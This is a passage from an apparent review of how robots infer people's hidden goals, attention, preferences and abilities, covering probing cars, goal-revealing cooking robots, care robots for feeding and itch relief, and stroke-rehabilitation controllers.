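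The solution to a full POMDP would include such nudges without a separate reward for information. Sadigh and colleagues considered POMDPs too hard to solve for this problem, so they added information gain to a reward for avoiding collisions and set the weighting between the two by experiment. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes such added information rewards as hard to design and weight, and offers a planner that trades off learning against performance without them.

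Eight people tested the car in a driving simulator, where it nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. Each person drove both attentively and while playing a phone game, with this car and with a passive one that updated its estimate of their attention but acted only to avoid collisions. The active car estimated attention more accurately whether people were attentive or distracted. It also backed off when drivers were distracted, for example by returning to its own lane.

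The reported p-values, below 0.0001, are probably too small, since the analysis seems to treat many moments from each drive as independent observations. But the experimenters had told people when to use the phone, so they could check the estimates against a known condition. BAIT had no such check for real drivers.

Probing gives better evidence than watching when different explanations ordinarily predict the same behaviour, as with the person who kept choosing orange in the tower task. However, a probe can only distinguish between explanations that the designer has supplied, so a driver who sees the car and holds their speed to keep it out may look distracted. Sadigh and colleagues also note that probing could change the driver's state, such as by making a defensive driver more aggressive.

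### Critical decision points

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, used the same idea to infer goals in the everyday sense, such as which meal a person is cooking or where a player is going to hide. Their robot has a list of goals and, for each goal $g$, a "policy bank" of $n_g$ ways in which someone might pursue it. Each policy $\pi_g^i$ gives the probability of the person's next action $a$ in state $s$ after history $h$. The robot averages these probabilities and uses them to update its belief:

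$$\bar\pi_g(a \mid s,h) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\pi_g^i(a \mid s,h), \qquad b'(g) \propto \bar\pi_g(a \mid s,h)\, b(g)$$

A critical decision point is a state in which people with different goals would act differently. To find such states, the researchers add up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

$$M(s,h) = \sum_{g<g'} D\big(\bar\pi_g(\cdot \mid s,h),\ \bar\pi_{g'}(\cdot \mid s,h)\big)$$

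$D$ is a distance between two probability distributions, and a state qualifies if $M$ exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose someone making stew puts the next ingredient in the pan with probability 0.9 and in the bowl with probability 0.1, and these probabilities are reversed for someone making salad. If both meals were equally likely beforehand, seeing the person take the more likely action for their meal raises the probability of that meal to 0.9. At an earlier step, when both cooks would fetch a tomato, watching the person doesn't help identify the meal.

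$M$ does not depend on the robot's current belief, so a state can score highly by separating some of the 435 pairs of 30 recipes even if the robot has already ruled those recipes out. Ghose and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a robot that maximises information gain may keep exploring whatever it is currently unsure about. In the cooking task, though, their robot scores plans by how much each plan would change its belief, which is close to information gain.

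To plan, the robot builds a tree that alternates its own possible actions with the person's likely responses, assuming the currently most probable goal. In the cooking task it looks four actions ahead and considers the five likeliest actions at each point, which gives up to 625 continuations. It scores each one by

$$\lambda_1\, G + \lambda_2\, \Delta$$

where $G$ is the generality of the actions, meaning how often they occur across the policy bank, and $\Delta$ is the change in belief. The weights are 1 and 10. The robot takes the first action of the best continuation, observes the person's response and builds a new tree. This method is called receding-horizon planning because the end of the plan moves forward with every step. The researchers write the score as a cost to minimise, but their description calls for general actions and large changes in belief.

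The robot can take general actions, which are useful whatever the person is making, and leave the more specific ones to the person. If the person could be making either parfait or oatmeal, the robot can fetch a spoon, which both need. The person then fetches sugar for the parfait or salt for the oatmeal, which reveals the goal. This works partly because, under the rules of the task, the two take turns and neither can wait or repeat an action. In a real kitchen, the person could wait for the robot to do something else.

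### Inferring which of 30 meals a person is making

The researchers simulated people cooking each of the 30 recipes and compared four robots. One used information gain, following Sadigh and colleagues. Another looked for critical decision points but ignored the history of the interaction. The third used Bayesian Delegation, which infers what each partner is working on but does not steer the person. Ghose and colleagues then ran two demonstrations with a real robot arm, in which one of the researchers played the human cook. The number of extra steps the team needed was:

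| Method | Simulation (average) | Real robot, smoothie | Real robot, parfait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

A perfect simulated run took 18.7 steps on average, so the differences are large. The full method first guessed the right recipe within the first third of a run and typically made its last wrong guess around the midpoint. Without the history, the robot fetched combinations that no recipe uses, such as a glass and a mixing spoon.

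These conditions were close to ideal for the robot. The simulated cooks followed valid recipes without mistakes, and the researchers had trained the robot's goal-prediction network on 300,000 valid sequences for the same recipes. Bayesian Delegation also looked only two actions ahead, so its poor result is not due only to the lack of probing.

Comparing the full method with versions that used only one part of the score is more informative. With generality alone, the robot predicted goals well but wasted steps on actions that did not advance the meal. With the change in belief alone, it wasted fewer steps but predicted goals poorly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving the specific steps to the person rather than from calculating which response would be most informative.

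In the real kitchen, the robot did not recognise actions by sight, so the researcher described each one aloud. This makes the demonstration less convincing as a solution for places where people cannot talk. Someone who can say they are adding kale can also say they are making a smoothie, although naming the dish may not specify every detail.

The system also assumes that people never change their goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) had already dropped this assumption in a related system, described in *I've Changed My Mind*. Their system keeps several subsets of the person's past actions that might still be relevant. If none of them fits any known way of reaching a goal, the robot infers that the person has switched goals and looks for earlier actions that could also serve a new goal, such as chopping vegetables, which is useful for a salad or a stew.

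The researchers simulated all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, and some simulations included cooks who made a mistake in 10% of steps. After a cook switched recipes, the robot identified the new goal sooner than a Bayesian method that allowed for changing goals but only watched the cook. The robot still needed a list of goals and policies, and the only human partner was again a researcher. It could mistake someone cooking an unlisted dish for someone who keeps changing their mind.

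### When people have reason to mislead

In the competitive test, a robot seeker tries to catch a hider controlled by a person. Both are small wheeled robots with forward-facing cameras. The seeker has a list of routes the hider might follow and a map of the places where those routes diverge. *Planning with Critical Decision Points* (Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues, 2024) first reported this game, and the 2026 paper gives the same results for the real robots.

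The seeker first lets the hider see it, which makes the hider flee towards one of these places. The seeker then moves out of view so that the hider returns to its route, and watches which way the hider goes. In four simulated environments, with six to eight possible routes each, the seeker caught the hider faster with this method than by exploring at random or by always trying to get closer. Getting closer often made the hider flee again, so its route was harder to infer.

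In the real room, a researcher steered the hider along six routes, with five trials per route. The seeker took 27 time steps on average to catch it. Random exploration took 39 steps longer and pursuit 24 steps longer. The results show that the seeker can infer a route by triggering a reaction, but the hider was barely competing. It followed an assigned route, made a fixed evasive movement when it saw the seeker, and then resumed the same route, never pretending to go somewhere else.

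A real opponent has most reason to feint where the seeker looks for evidence. Suppose the seeker's model predicts that players turn left with probability 0.9 if they are heading for the left hiding place and 0.1 if they are heading for the right one. If both hiding places are equally likely beforehand, a left turn makes the seeker 90% sure of the left one. If players heading right actually feint left half the time, the correct probability is 64%. If they feint nine times in ten, the turn is no evidence either way. Adding feints to the policy bank would correct the seeker's belief but leave fewer places where the routes clearly differ. The best remaining evidence would come from moves that put a feinting player at a disadvantage, such as a long detour.

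Research on deceptive path planning suggests that feints can work. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), people watched software agents that chose paths to conceal their destination. After seeing a quarter of a path, people guessed the destination little better than chance. They knew that the agents might be deceptive, and early on they also tended to misread honest paths. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to observers that learn over repeated encounters.

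Drivers may also have reason to mislead the car. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pride and Prejudice* that people can exploit cautious automated cars. The car in Sadigh and colleagues' study backed off from distracted drivers, so an attentive driver who learned this could keep the lane by ignoring the nudge. The car would then record this deliberate refusal as inattention.

### What probing costs the person

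When a robot probes a person's goals, the person may have to brake, wait or do a step that the robot could have done. The reward for information in the driving study did not account for the other driver's lost time, and Sadigh and colleagues said they had not tested whether people would accept the car's behaviour. The cooking studies counted extra steps but not effort or annoyance, and they used simulations or researchers as partners.

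Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, asked people about working with an information-seeking robot. The hidden variable was a reward function describing which jobs a person would like to do themselves, such as handling fragile objects. The robot favoured states in which the person's next choice could reveal this preference, and stopped seeking information once its leading hypotheses predicted the same choice.

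In simulation, seeking information lowered the team's reward in the first round, partly because the robot sometimes waited instead of clearing objects. It gave no significant advantage overall. Five people then played an online object-clearing game with this robot and three other robots. In the third and final round, their teams earned 86% of the best possible reward with the information-seeking robot and 72% with the same robot without the information term. Participants also gave the information-seeking robot the highest average rating as a partner. With five people and no statistical tests, this is only weak evidence that probing can be acceptable. Calculating the reward percentages required knowing each participant's reward function, so the experimenters had probably assigned the preferences.

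Probing may bother drivers more, because they have to judge quickly what the other car will do. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant complained that an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". That study did not test probing, but a car that inches forward to observe a reaction could give the same impression. But people may be used to other drivers testing them. Li and colleagues modelled drivers as signalling their intentions and probing each other's preferences. When fitted to recorded traffic, their model reduced errors in predicting necessary lane changes by up to 20% compared with a model without such communication.

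Designers can limit the danger of probing. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) let a car probe only if the average penalty assigned to the worst predicted outcomes stays below a threshold. They describe this as keeping within people's tolerance for risk, but the designer chooses the threshold. They tested the car only in simulation.

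A robot can also ask directly. The method in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) chooses questions that are informative and easy for the person to answer, and determines when further questions would be redundant or too burdensome. In a user study, it learned people's reward functions faster than methods that considered only the robot's uncertainty. A robot learns little from a question the person cannot answer, even if it is very uncertain about the reply. The same applies to physical probes, since a driver who has no time to react sensibly to a nudge gives poor evidence of what they want.

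## Care robots that must fit the movements and wishes of a user

Some people cannot respond clearly to a robot's probe however much time they have. A person with a spinal cord injury may badly want a robot to scratch an itch but be able to move their arm only slightly. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for such cases, PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding). The robot infers a partner latent from the person's movements and uses it to decide how to help.

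### Predicting a simulated patient's movements

In the main task, a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair has to scratch an itch somewhere on a person's right arm. The robot can sense the person's joint positions and the forces of contact, but not where the itch is. An encoder reads the last four time steps of the interaction and returns a latent $z$ of four numbers. From $z$, a decoder predicts the person's next movement, $a^H_{t+1}$. Training reduces

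$$\lVert D_\phi(z) - a^H_{t+1} \rVert^2 + c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(E_\theta(z;\tau_{1:t})\,\|\,\mathcal N\big)$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second, with weight $c$, is the same kind of penalty that TALENTS uses. LILI and RILI learn their latents by predicting rewards. A robot in someone's home receives no reward signal when it relieves an itch, but it can observe how the person moves.

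The robot's policy takes $z$ and the current observation as input and is trained together with the encoder. It learns partly by trial and error and partly by copying an expert robot that knew where the itch was. The combined objective weights the copying loss ten times as heavily as the prediction error. The latent can therefore pick up information about the itch from the expert's actions as well as from the patient's movements.

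He and colleagues created the patients by training simulated people and robots together to relieve the itch. No real people took part. The researchers varied the position of the itch and the penalty for moving, which was proportional to the square of the movement. Patients with a higher penalty kept their arms steadier and were more likely to hold out the itchy spot than to scratch it themselves.

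The researchers divided the surface of the arm into four parts, trained the robot on patients with itches in three of them, and tested it on patients with itches in the fourth. They did this for three sets of patients. The scores below are for the unseen patients, on a scale where a robot that knows the hidden information would score about 1:

| Patients | PALM with adaptation | PALM without adaptation | PALM trained without predicting movements | Recurrent network with no separate latent |
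|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere on the arm | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Anywhere, with three costs of moving | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

"Adaptation" means the robot works with the new patient for 25 episodes, about 150 seconds in all, and then makes one to five small adjustments to its networks to predict that patient better. This needs no reward, so it would be possible with a real person. Adaptation raised the scores by 0.01 to 0.03.

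PALM also did better on unseen patients than LILI, RILI and RMA, a method first developed for walking robots. One version of RMA received the true position of each training patient's itch, but it still placed unseen patients far from the most similar training patients in its latent space. RILI did fairly well when the itches lay along a line, but worse as the patients became more varied.

The third column shows results for PALM trained without predicting what patients do. The robot did about as well in the first set and only slightly worse in the others, so prediction may not be the main reason PALM works. Training the encoder and policy together mattered much more. When the researchers trained the encoder first and then froze it, the scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.21. The latent seems to have been useful mainly because training the policy shaped it, with help from an expert that had access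 to the answer.

Prediction helped more in a simpler task, where the robot had to move a simulated person to a hidden target. The person always pushed at right angles to the target's direction, so each target produced a different push. PALM's latents formed a ring that matched the possible directions, although the robot never received those directions during training. The ToMnet's embeddings had similarly grouped agents by their favourite object.

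In the bathing task, the robot had to clean a patch of skin on the forearm of a person lying in bed. It trained with 18 simulated patients and was then tested with 6 new ones. PALM again did best, but by a smaller margin. A possible reason, according to He and colleagues, is that a robot could succeed simply by keeping in contact with the forearm while the patient turned the arm to bring the right patch into place.

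### One movement with several causes

PALM's four numbers do not separate the location of the itch from how hard the patient finds it to move. With real patients, they would also have to reflect how each person likes to be touched. The simulated patients did not differ in this preference, and all of them wanted the robot's help. The researchers use a penalty for moving to represent limited mobility, but it describes equally well a person who can move freely and prefers to keep still.

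Suppose a patient moves their arm $a$ centimetres towards the robot and chooses $a$ to maximise $wa - ka^2$, where $w$ is how much they want the robot's touch and $k$ is how hard it is for them to move. The maximum is at $a = w/(2k)$. A patient who badly wants an itch scratched but finds it hard to move, with $w = 12$ and $k = 6$, moves 1 centimetre, and so does a patient who moves easily but would rather be left alone, with $w = 2$ and $k = 1$. If the rest of the interaction looks the same, the two patients get the same $z$ and the robot treats them alike, even though reaching further in would help the first and bother the second.

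As with the person who kept choosing orange blocks, better prediction would not show which of the two explanations is correct. Withdrawing the robot's arm to see who follows would not help much either, since one patient cannot follow and the other does not want to.

One remedy is to measure ability separately. *GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) uses scores from two standard arm tests that occupational therapists give. An encoder compresses the scores into four numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to predict which arm positions the person can reach. The training data came from 11 people without impairments, who wore resistance bands to imitate several kinds of limited movement. The scores made predictions more accurate for people outside the training data, but the system could not distinguish between people with the same kind of limitation.

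Five of the participants put the bands on again and took objects from a real robot. They grasped the objects more often when the robot used GRACE than when it assumed that everyone had a long reach. They also felt they used their own abilities more with GRACE than when the robot assumed a short reach. A robot with this estimate could recognise that the second patient in the example was able to move further, but it would still have to find out why they had not.

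### What people say about robot-assisted feeding

People may also want a robot to decide more or less for itself, and a latent learned for finding an itch need not capture that preference. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) asked people with mobility impairments about a robot arm that feeds the user pieces of fruit. Ten people, aged 28 to 57, tried the robot in person, and eight others watched videos of an actor using it.

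With low autonomy, the user chose how the robot speared the fruit, when it brought the fruit to their mouth, and at what angle. Three other versions each automated one of these choices. In some trials with these versions, the researchers made the robot fail once before it succeeded.

Participants had no statistically significant preference for any of the four versions. Ratings leaned towards low autonomy when the alternative made mistakes, especially among those who watched the videos. People felt that low autonomy gave them more control over the meal than a robot that made wrong choices on its own. They found low autonomy more work than the fully autonomous robot they had tried earlier, but automating a single choice did not noticeably reduce the effort.

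This is weak evidence that people want less autonomy. The sample was small, and the low-autonomy robot never failed, because the researchers assumed that users would choose actions that worked. People may have objected more to dropped fruit than to a robot that makes decisions. On average, they said they would accept errors in picking up food about 30% of the time and errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. Nobody noticed when the robot waited five seconds too long before approaching.

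In interviews, participants differed in how much control they wanted. One man with very limited movement disliked choosing each step and wanted to give a single command, but he also wanted to control the robot's speed. Another wanted the robot to act autonomously until something went wrong, and then to ask him what to do. The six participants with greater limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the four with milder ones (p < 0.03), perhaps because those four expected more of the robot.

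People significantly preferred to control the robot by voice when they ate alone and on a screen when they ate with someone else. A robot that learned a person's habits from solitary meals could therefore be wrong at the first dinner with a friend, even though the person's abilities had not changed.

The stakes of a task can have a similar effect. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants wanted more control over risky household tasks, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies. But users largely kept their sense of agency with an autonomous robot they had programmed themselves. People may be comfortable letting a robot act on its own if they have set the rules.

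### Combining inference with questions and settings

A simple way to give users a say is to let them decide how readily the robot acts on what it infers. The feeding system in *WAFFLE* (2025) uses wearable sensors to predict when a person is ready for a bite, and the user sets a threshold for how assertive the robot is. The researchers tested it with two people with motor impairments and 15 without. In *Control Without Control* (2026), participants said that such implicit control reduced their workload, but they had to watch the robot more closely when its timing did not match their expectations.

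Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *Coloring Between the Lines*, went further and gave the robot a separate estimate for each thing it needs to learn about a user. For feeding, these include a number for how much the user minds the robot's arm blocking their view, a short written summary of the sauces they like, and a description of how they want to signal that they are ready for a bite.

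The robot plans each action by searching for a solution that satisfies a list of constraints. Some are fixed, such as avoiding collisions and staying within the arm's reach. Many solutions usually remain, and the robot uses its estimates to choose one that suits the user. After some actions it asks the user a question, such as whether the arm is in the way or which sauce they would like next. A language model turns the answers about sauces into the written summary.

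The robot can also choose actions that will teach it the most. If $\mathcal C_p$ is the set of personal constraints and $v$ is a possible plan, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal C_p|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal C_p} H\big(C(v)\big)$$

subject to all the fixed constraints. $H$ is the entropy of the robot's prediction about whether the plan will satisfy the user. Suppose a robot that fetches books is 90% sure that someone who enjoyed *1984* will like *Fahrenheit 451*, but has no idea whether they will like *The Double Helix*. The second prediction is the more uncertain one, so it brings *The Double Helix*. Unlike a car nudging into another driver's lane, the robot has to stay within its safety limits while it experiments.

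In a simulation of this task, the robot learned the user's range of motion from failed handovers and, separately, their taste in books from complaints about the book. This separates two causes that PALM's latent representation can mix, but only because the designers decided in advance which causes to look for.

Sixty people then took part in an online study of five imagined meals, which differed in the food, the table, and whether the person was with a friend or watching television. For each meal, participants compared two sets of choices, one from the learning system and one from a version that did not learn, without knowing which was which. The choices covered the position of the plate and the arm, the sauce, the signal for a bite, and whether the robot should speak. Participants then gave their own ideal choices and judged from pictures whether the arm would block their view.

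From the second meal onwards, participants significantly preferred the learning system's choices (p < 0.005). The system also predicted their answers more accurately with each meal. PALM had no such direct check against stated preferences. Because the other version received no answers at all, the study shows that asking people and remembering their answers helps, but not how much the choice of questions added or whether a menu of settings would have worked as well.

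The participants were also judging meals on a website. Only one person later ate a meal from the real robot, which moved the plate to keep their view clear. When the researchers added a drink to the table, the robot used what it had learned about the person's view to decide where to put it.

### What people can explain, and what it costs them

Spoken answers can give reasons that movements don't show. For *FEAST*, a feeding robot that users adjust by making requests, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating. One wanted the robot to move as fast as possible. Another said, "I have a trach and have to eat slowly", referring to a breathing tube in the neck. A robot could learn both speeds by watching, but it would not learn that the slow speed is a medical need that it should respect even when the person is hungry or in a hurry.

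Two of these people, who were also co-authors, each ate three meals with the robot at home. Both felt more in control than with their human caregivers. A language model translated their requests into settings within fixed safety limits, but sometimes did so incorrectly. When one user asked to press a button after taking a sip, the model also applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper. She asked the robot about its settings and corrected the mistake with a more detailed request.

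Asking users about their preferences can also tire them. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), 10 adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. One method asked them to compare pairs of robot behaviours. Covering everything would have taken 153 comparisons, but participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. Commenting in their own words took about six minutes and was much less demanding than the comparisons, while a plain questionnaire took about four minutes.

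A language model turned the comments into readable rules, each with a reason, such as keeping further away because the person felt unsafe. Participants generally agreed that the rules suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. Shankar and colleagues did not test whether these rules led to better robot behaviour than the questionnaire answers would have.

A robot can ask fewer questions if it watches the user first. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) compares the demands of tasks that a person does alone with those of tasks they delegate to the robot. If a receptionist usually delegates tasks that involve walking and then says "assist the student", the robot may offer to escort the student to the washroom. The robot cannot tell whether the receptionist delegates walking because it hurts or because someone has to stay at the desk, but it only makes an offer,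 which the receptionist can decline.

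## Rehabilitation robots that estimate ability and fatigue

A care robot can help people by sparing them unwanted effort, but in rehabilitation, effort is part of the treatment. Someone relearning to reach after a stroke has to practise movements that are hard for them, so what they would choose during a session may not help them recover. A patient may want to rest now and also want to be able to get dressed without help in six months.

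In *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009) suggest a "Slacking Hypothesis", that a robot that helps too much could reduce recovery by encouraging patients to put in less effort or attention. Researchers generally think the nervous system needs the patient's own effort to relearn a movement. In one study, people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when a stiff robot guided their walking than when therapists helped them by hand.

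Too little help is also a problem, because it can discourage patients. A stroke patient in one study said, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" *AR3n* (2023), which describes a controller trained by reinforcement learning, warns that overly hard exercises can make patients anxious and lead them to quit.

Even a perfect estimate of a patient's ability and fatigue would not settle how hard the exercise should be, because the best level of difficulty is unclear. In a trial that Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer review, some stroke patients trained with a robot that assisted their movements and others with a robot that resisted them. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them.

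### A POMDP for reaching exercises

In *The development of an adaptive upper-limb stroke rehabilitation robotic system*, Kan, Huq and colleagues (2011) used a POMDP to choose exercises for stroke patients. The patient pushes a handle forward to a target shown on a screen, often against resistance, and then brings it back. Patients who find this hard may twist their body or lift their shoulder to reach the target, which therapists call compensation. The handle detects the shoulder movement. Three light sensors on the back of the chair detect twisting, because light reaches them when the patient's back leaves the chair.

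Before each reach, the software chooses one of three distances and one of three resistance levels, or stops the exercise so that the patient can rest. That makes ten possible actions. The model contains these variables:

| Variable | Values | How the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | yes or no | Infers it |
| Range at each of the three resistance levels | none, near, middle or far target | Infers it |
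| Learning rate | low, medium or high | Infers it |
| Stretch, or how far the exercise goes beyond the patient's range | −2 to +9 | Calculates it from the range and the chosen exercise |
| Time to reach the target | never reached, slow or normal | Observes it |
| Control, or how well the hand stays on a straight path | none, minimum or maximum | Observes it |
| Compensation | yes or no | Observes it |

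The variables combine into 82,944 possible states. Kan and colleagues set the probabilities by hand, mostly with S-shaped curves that they call pace functions. For compensation, the curve gives the probability that a patient with fatigue $f$ will compensate at stretch $s$:

$$\phi(s,f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-m-m(f))/w}}$$

Here $m$ is the stretch at which a rested patient compensates half the time, $w$ sets how steep the curve is, and $m(f)$ shifts the curve when the patient is tired. In the researchers' example, a rested patient compensates with probability 0.9 at a stretch of 3 and 0.1 at a stretch of −1, so $m$ is 1.

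Suppose fatigue shifts this curve by two units and the software currently estimates a 20% probability of fatigue. At a stretch of 0, a rested patient compensates 25% of the time and a tired one 75%. If the patient compensates, Bayes' rule raises the probability of fatigue to 43%. At a stretch of 3, even a rested patient usually compensates, so compensation raises the probability only to about 22%. The model can therefore distinguish fatigue from an attempt at something too difficult, provided that its estimate of the patient's range is right.

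The software earns the largest reward when the patient reaches the furthest target at maximum resistance. It earns smaller rewards for setting targets at or beyond the patient's current range, and for reaches that are well controlled, at normal speed and free of compensation. It earns nothing when the patient is tired, misses the target, loses control or compensates. These are a therapist's goals, and the reward does not include whether the patient enjoys the exercise or wants to stop.

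### One patient and one therapist

Because ethics approval was delayed, Kan and colleagues had only one patient, about seven months after a stroke, and one physical therapist. The patient and therapist met for six one-hour sessions over two weeks. Before each reach, the therapist agreed or disagreed with the software's decision. If the therapist disagreed, the robot carried out the therapist's choice.

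The therapist agreed with 94% of the decisions about distance, 90% of those about resistance and 43% of those about whether to stop. Overall agreement was about 65%.

The high figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that always chose the hardest exercise might have matched the therapist about as often. The patient managed the furthest target at maximum resistance in the first session, and the software mostly repeated this setting afterward. The patient kept saying the exercise was "too easy", and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tuned the resistance to this person. Since the patient was already at the top of the scale, the estimate of range could not show further improvement.

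The published totals of 636 trials and 1,154 decisions also indicate how often the software recommended stopping. If each trial included one decision about whether to stop, and each trial in which the software recommended continuing included two more, it recommended continuing in 259 trials and stopping in 377. Assuming the therapist never wanted a break that the software had not recommended, she accepted only about 14 of those 377 recommendations.

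Kan and colleagues point out that agreement rises to about 94% if one discards repeated calls to stop. Discarding them is reasonable for counting separate disagreements, because the software kept calling for a stop until the therapist agreed, but it also removes the evidence of how early the first call came. The researchers concluded that patients tired too quickly in their model. In simulation, they lengthened the exercise by raising the model's penalty for stopping or lowering its probability of fatigue.

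The therapist also wanted to vary the distance and resistance at random so that the patient could practise control. The software could never do this, even with better estimates of fatigue and range, because its reward covered only strengthening.

For a later version, Kan and colleagues proposed a continuous scale of resistance. The software would estimate the patient's chance of success at each level and choose the highest level with at least a 50% chance. In their simulation, it raised the resistance from 9.3 to 10.3 after a success and lowered it after a failure. This version would suit a wider range of patients, but choosing 50% means deciding how often people should fail. Someone who finds failure discouraging might do more exercise with a threshold of 80%.

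### Learning how much force a patient lacks

Kan and colleagues' software chooses an exercise and then waits to see how it goes. Assist-as-needed control instead adjusts the robot's help during the movement, with the aim of giving only as much as the patient needs. Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, developed such a controller for Pneu-WREX, an air-powered frame that supports a patient's arm. The patient tries to keep a cursor on a moving target, and the robot pushes the arm with a force

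$$F = Y\hat a - K_P\,\tilde x - K_D\,\dot{\tilde x}$$

where $\tilde x$ is the hand's position relative to the target and $\dot{\tilde x}$ is how fast that changes. The last two terms act like a soft, damped spring, which lets the patient make mistakes. Most of the help comes from $Y\hat a$, the robot's learned model of the force that the patient lacks. The model covers the space around the patient with a grid of 120 points, with three numbers at each point for the force in three directions. $\hat a$ lists these 360 numbers, and $Y$ gives the most weight to points near the hand. Unlike the numbers in an embedding, they have a fixed physical meaning.

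The robot updates the model continuously:

$$\dot{\hat a} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,Y^{\top}(YY^{\top})^{-1}Y\hat a \;-\; \Gamma\, Y^{\top}\big(\dot{\tilde x} + \Lambda \tilde x\big)$$

The first term is the forgetting term that Wolbrecht and colleagues added. It makes the help decay with time constant $\tau$, mainly at the grid points near the hand, so the robot keeps what it has learned about other places. With $\tau$ at 10 seconds, as in the experiments, 20 newtons of help would shrink to 7.4 newtons after 10 seconds without error. The second term is a standard rule from adaptive control. It increases the help wherever the hand falls behind the target, at a rate set by $\Gamma$, while $\Lambda$ sets the weight of position errors relative to speed errors.

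A simplified case shows why forgetting matters. Suppose that an arm weighs $W$, the patient lifts with force $p$, and the hand hangs a distance $e$ below the target. If we ignore the soft spring, the robot's help changes at the rate

$$\dot F = g\,e - \frac{F}{\tau}$$

where $g$ sets how fast the robot learns. The hand settles when $F = W - p$, which gives

$$e = \frac{W-p}{g\tau}$$

Without forgetting, $\tau$ is infinite and the final error is zero however little the patient lifts, so the cursor returns to the target even if the patient stops trying. With forgetting, any weight left to the robot produces an error. If the arm weighs 40 newtons and $g\tau$ is 2,000 newtons per metre, the arm ends up 2 centimetres low when the robot carries all the weight and 1 centimetre low when the patient lifts half of it.

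### What patients did without the forgetting term

Wolbrecht and colleagues tested the controller with 11 people whose arms were still weak at least six months after a stroke. All of them reached every target with the robot's help. In earlier pilot tests, the researchers had told people to stay passive and raised the forgetting rate until the robot could no longer bring their arm to the target. They then used the highest rate at which the robot still could, so that even a passive patient would complete the exercise.

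In the main comparison, people moved between two targets 20 times. Without forgetting, the robot's upward force rose until it supported nearly 100% of the arm's weight, even though the researchers had told people to take an active part throughout. This happened with both mild and severe impairments. With forgetting, the robot gave significantly less help, and it gave less to people with milder impairments. Tracking errors rose but stayed below 2 centimetres.

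In another test, people relaxed for the first five back-and-forth movements and then started trying. The robot learned to carry the relaxed arm. When people began making an effort, the robot with forgetting reduced its force, but the one without it kept carrying most of the arm's weight.

Slacking need not be deliberate. Wolbrecht and colleagues connect it with research suggesting that the human motor system tends to save effort whenever errors are small. A related controller builds this tendency into its model of the person. In *Human-robot cooperative movement training* (2007), Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer describe the force $u$ that a person's muscles produce on successive steps as

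$$u_{i+1} = f_H\, u_i - g_H\, e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the error on step $i$, $g_H$ is how strongly the person corrects for it, and $f_H$, which is below 1, makes the force fade when there is no error. They looked for the robot force that would minimise a weighted sum of squared error and squared force. The answer has the same form, with its own forgetting factor

$$f_R = \frac{f_H}{1+\lambda K^2}$$

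where $K$ is the stiffness of the leg and $\lambda$ is the cost of robot force. Since $f_R$ is always smaller than $f_H$, the robot has to relax faster than the person does. If $f_H$ is 0.9 and $\lambda K^2$ is 0.5, then after three steps without error the person's muscles still produce 73% of their earlier force, while the robot produces 22%.

Emken and colleagues tested this with ten unimpaired people on a treadmill, using a robot to push one leg upwards to simulate an impairment. The controller prevented large errors while people learned to walk normally again. Its help faded to zero once the researchers made it ignore the small, normal variations between steps. However, adapting to a push over tens of steps is much easier than recovering from a stroke, and the researchers describe the experiment only as a starting point for rehabilitation.

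Wolbrecht and colleagues also did not test whether their patients recovered better with forgetting. They proposed comparing two groups trained at different forgetting rates. The groups would make nearly the same movements with different amounts of effort, so the comparison would be a good test of whether effort itself helps recovery.

### Measured ability depends on the robot

The robot's model measures how much force a person leaves to this particular robot, which depends on what happens when the person leaves more to it. If the model measured ability, its results would mean that the same 11 people could barely lift their arms with one controller but could lift part or most of the weight with the other, even though their muscles had not changed between the tests.

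The estimate is more useful with forgetting, because it then varies with the Fugl-Meyer score, a clinical measure of arm impairment made without the robot. But the final level of assistance depends on the forgetting rate as well as on the patient. A clinic that changed the rate between visits could mistake the resulting change in assistance for recovery. Repeating a fixed test without assistance would be safer, although the result would depend on effort as well as ability.

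This resembles the table-carrying study, where some people held out because they had learned that HERB would give way. In rehabilitation, though, the dependence can reinforce itself, because a robot that underestimates a patient helps more, the patient does less, and the lower effort seems to confirm the estimate. Better prediction would not reveal the problem, since the robot could predict a slacking patient's force very accurately.

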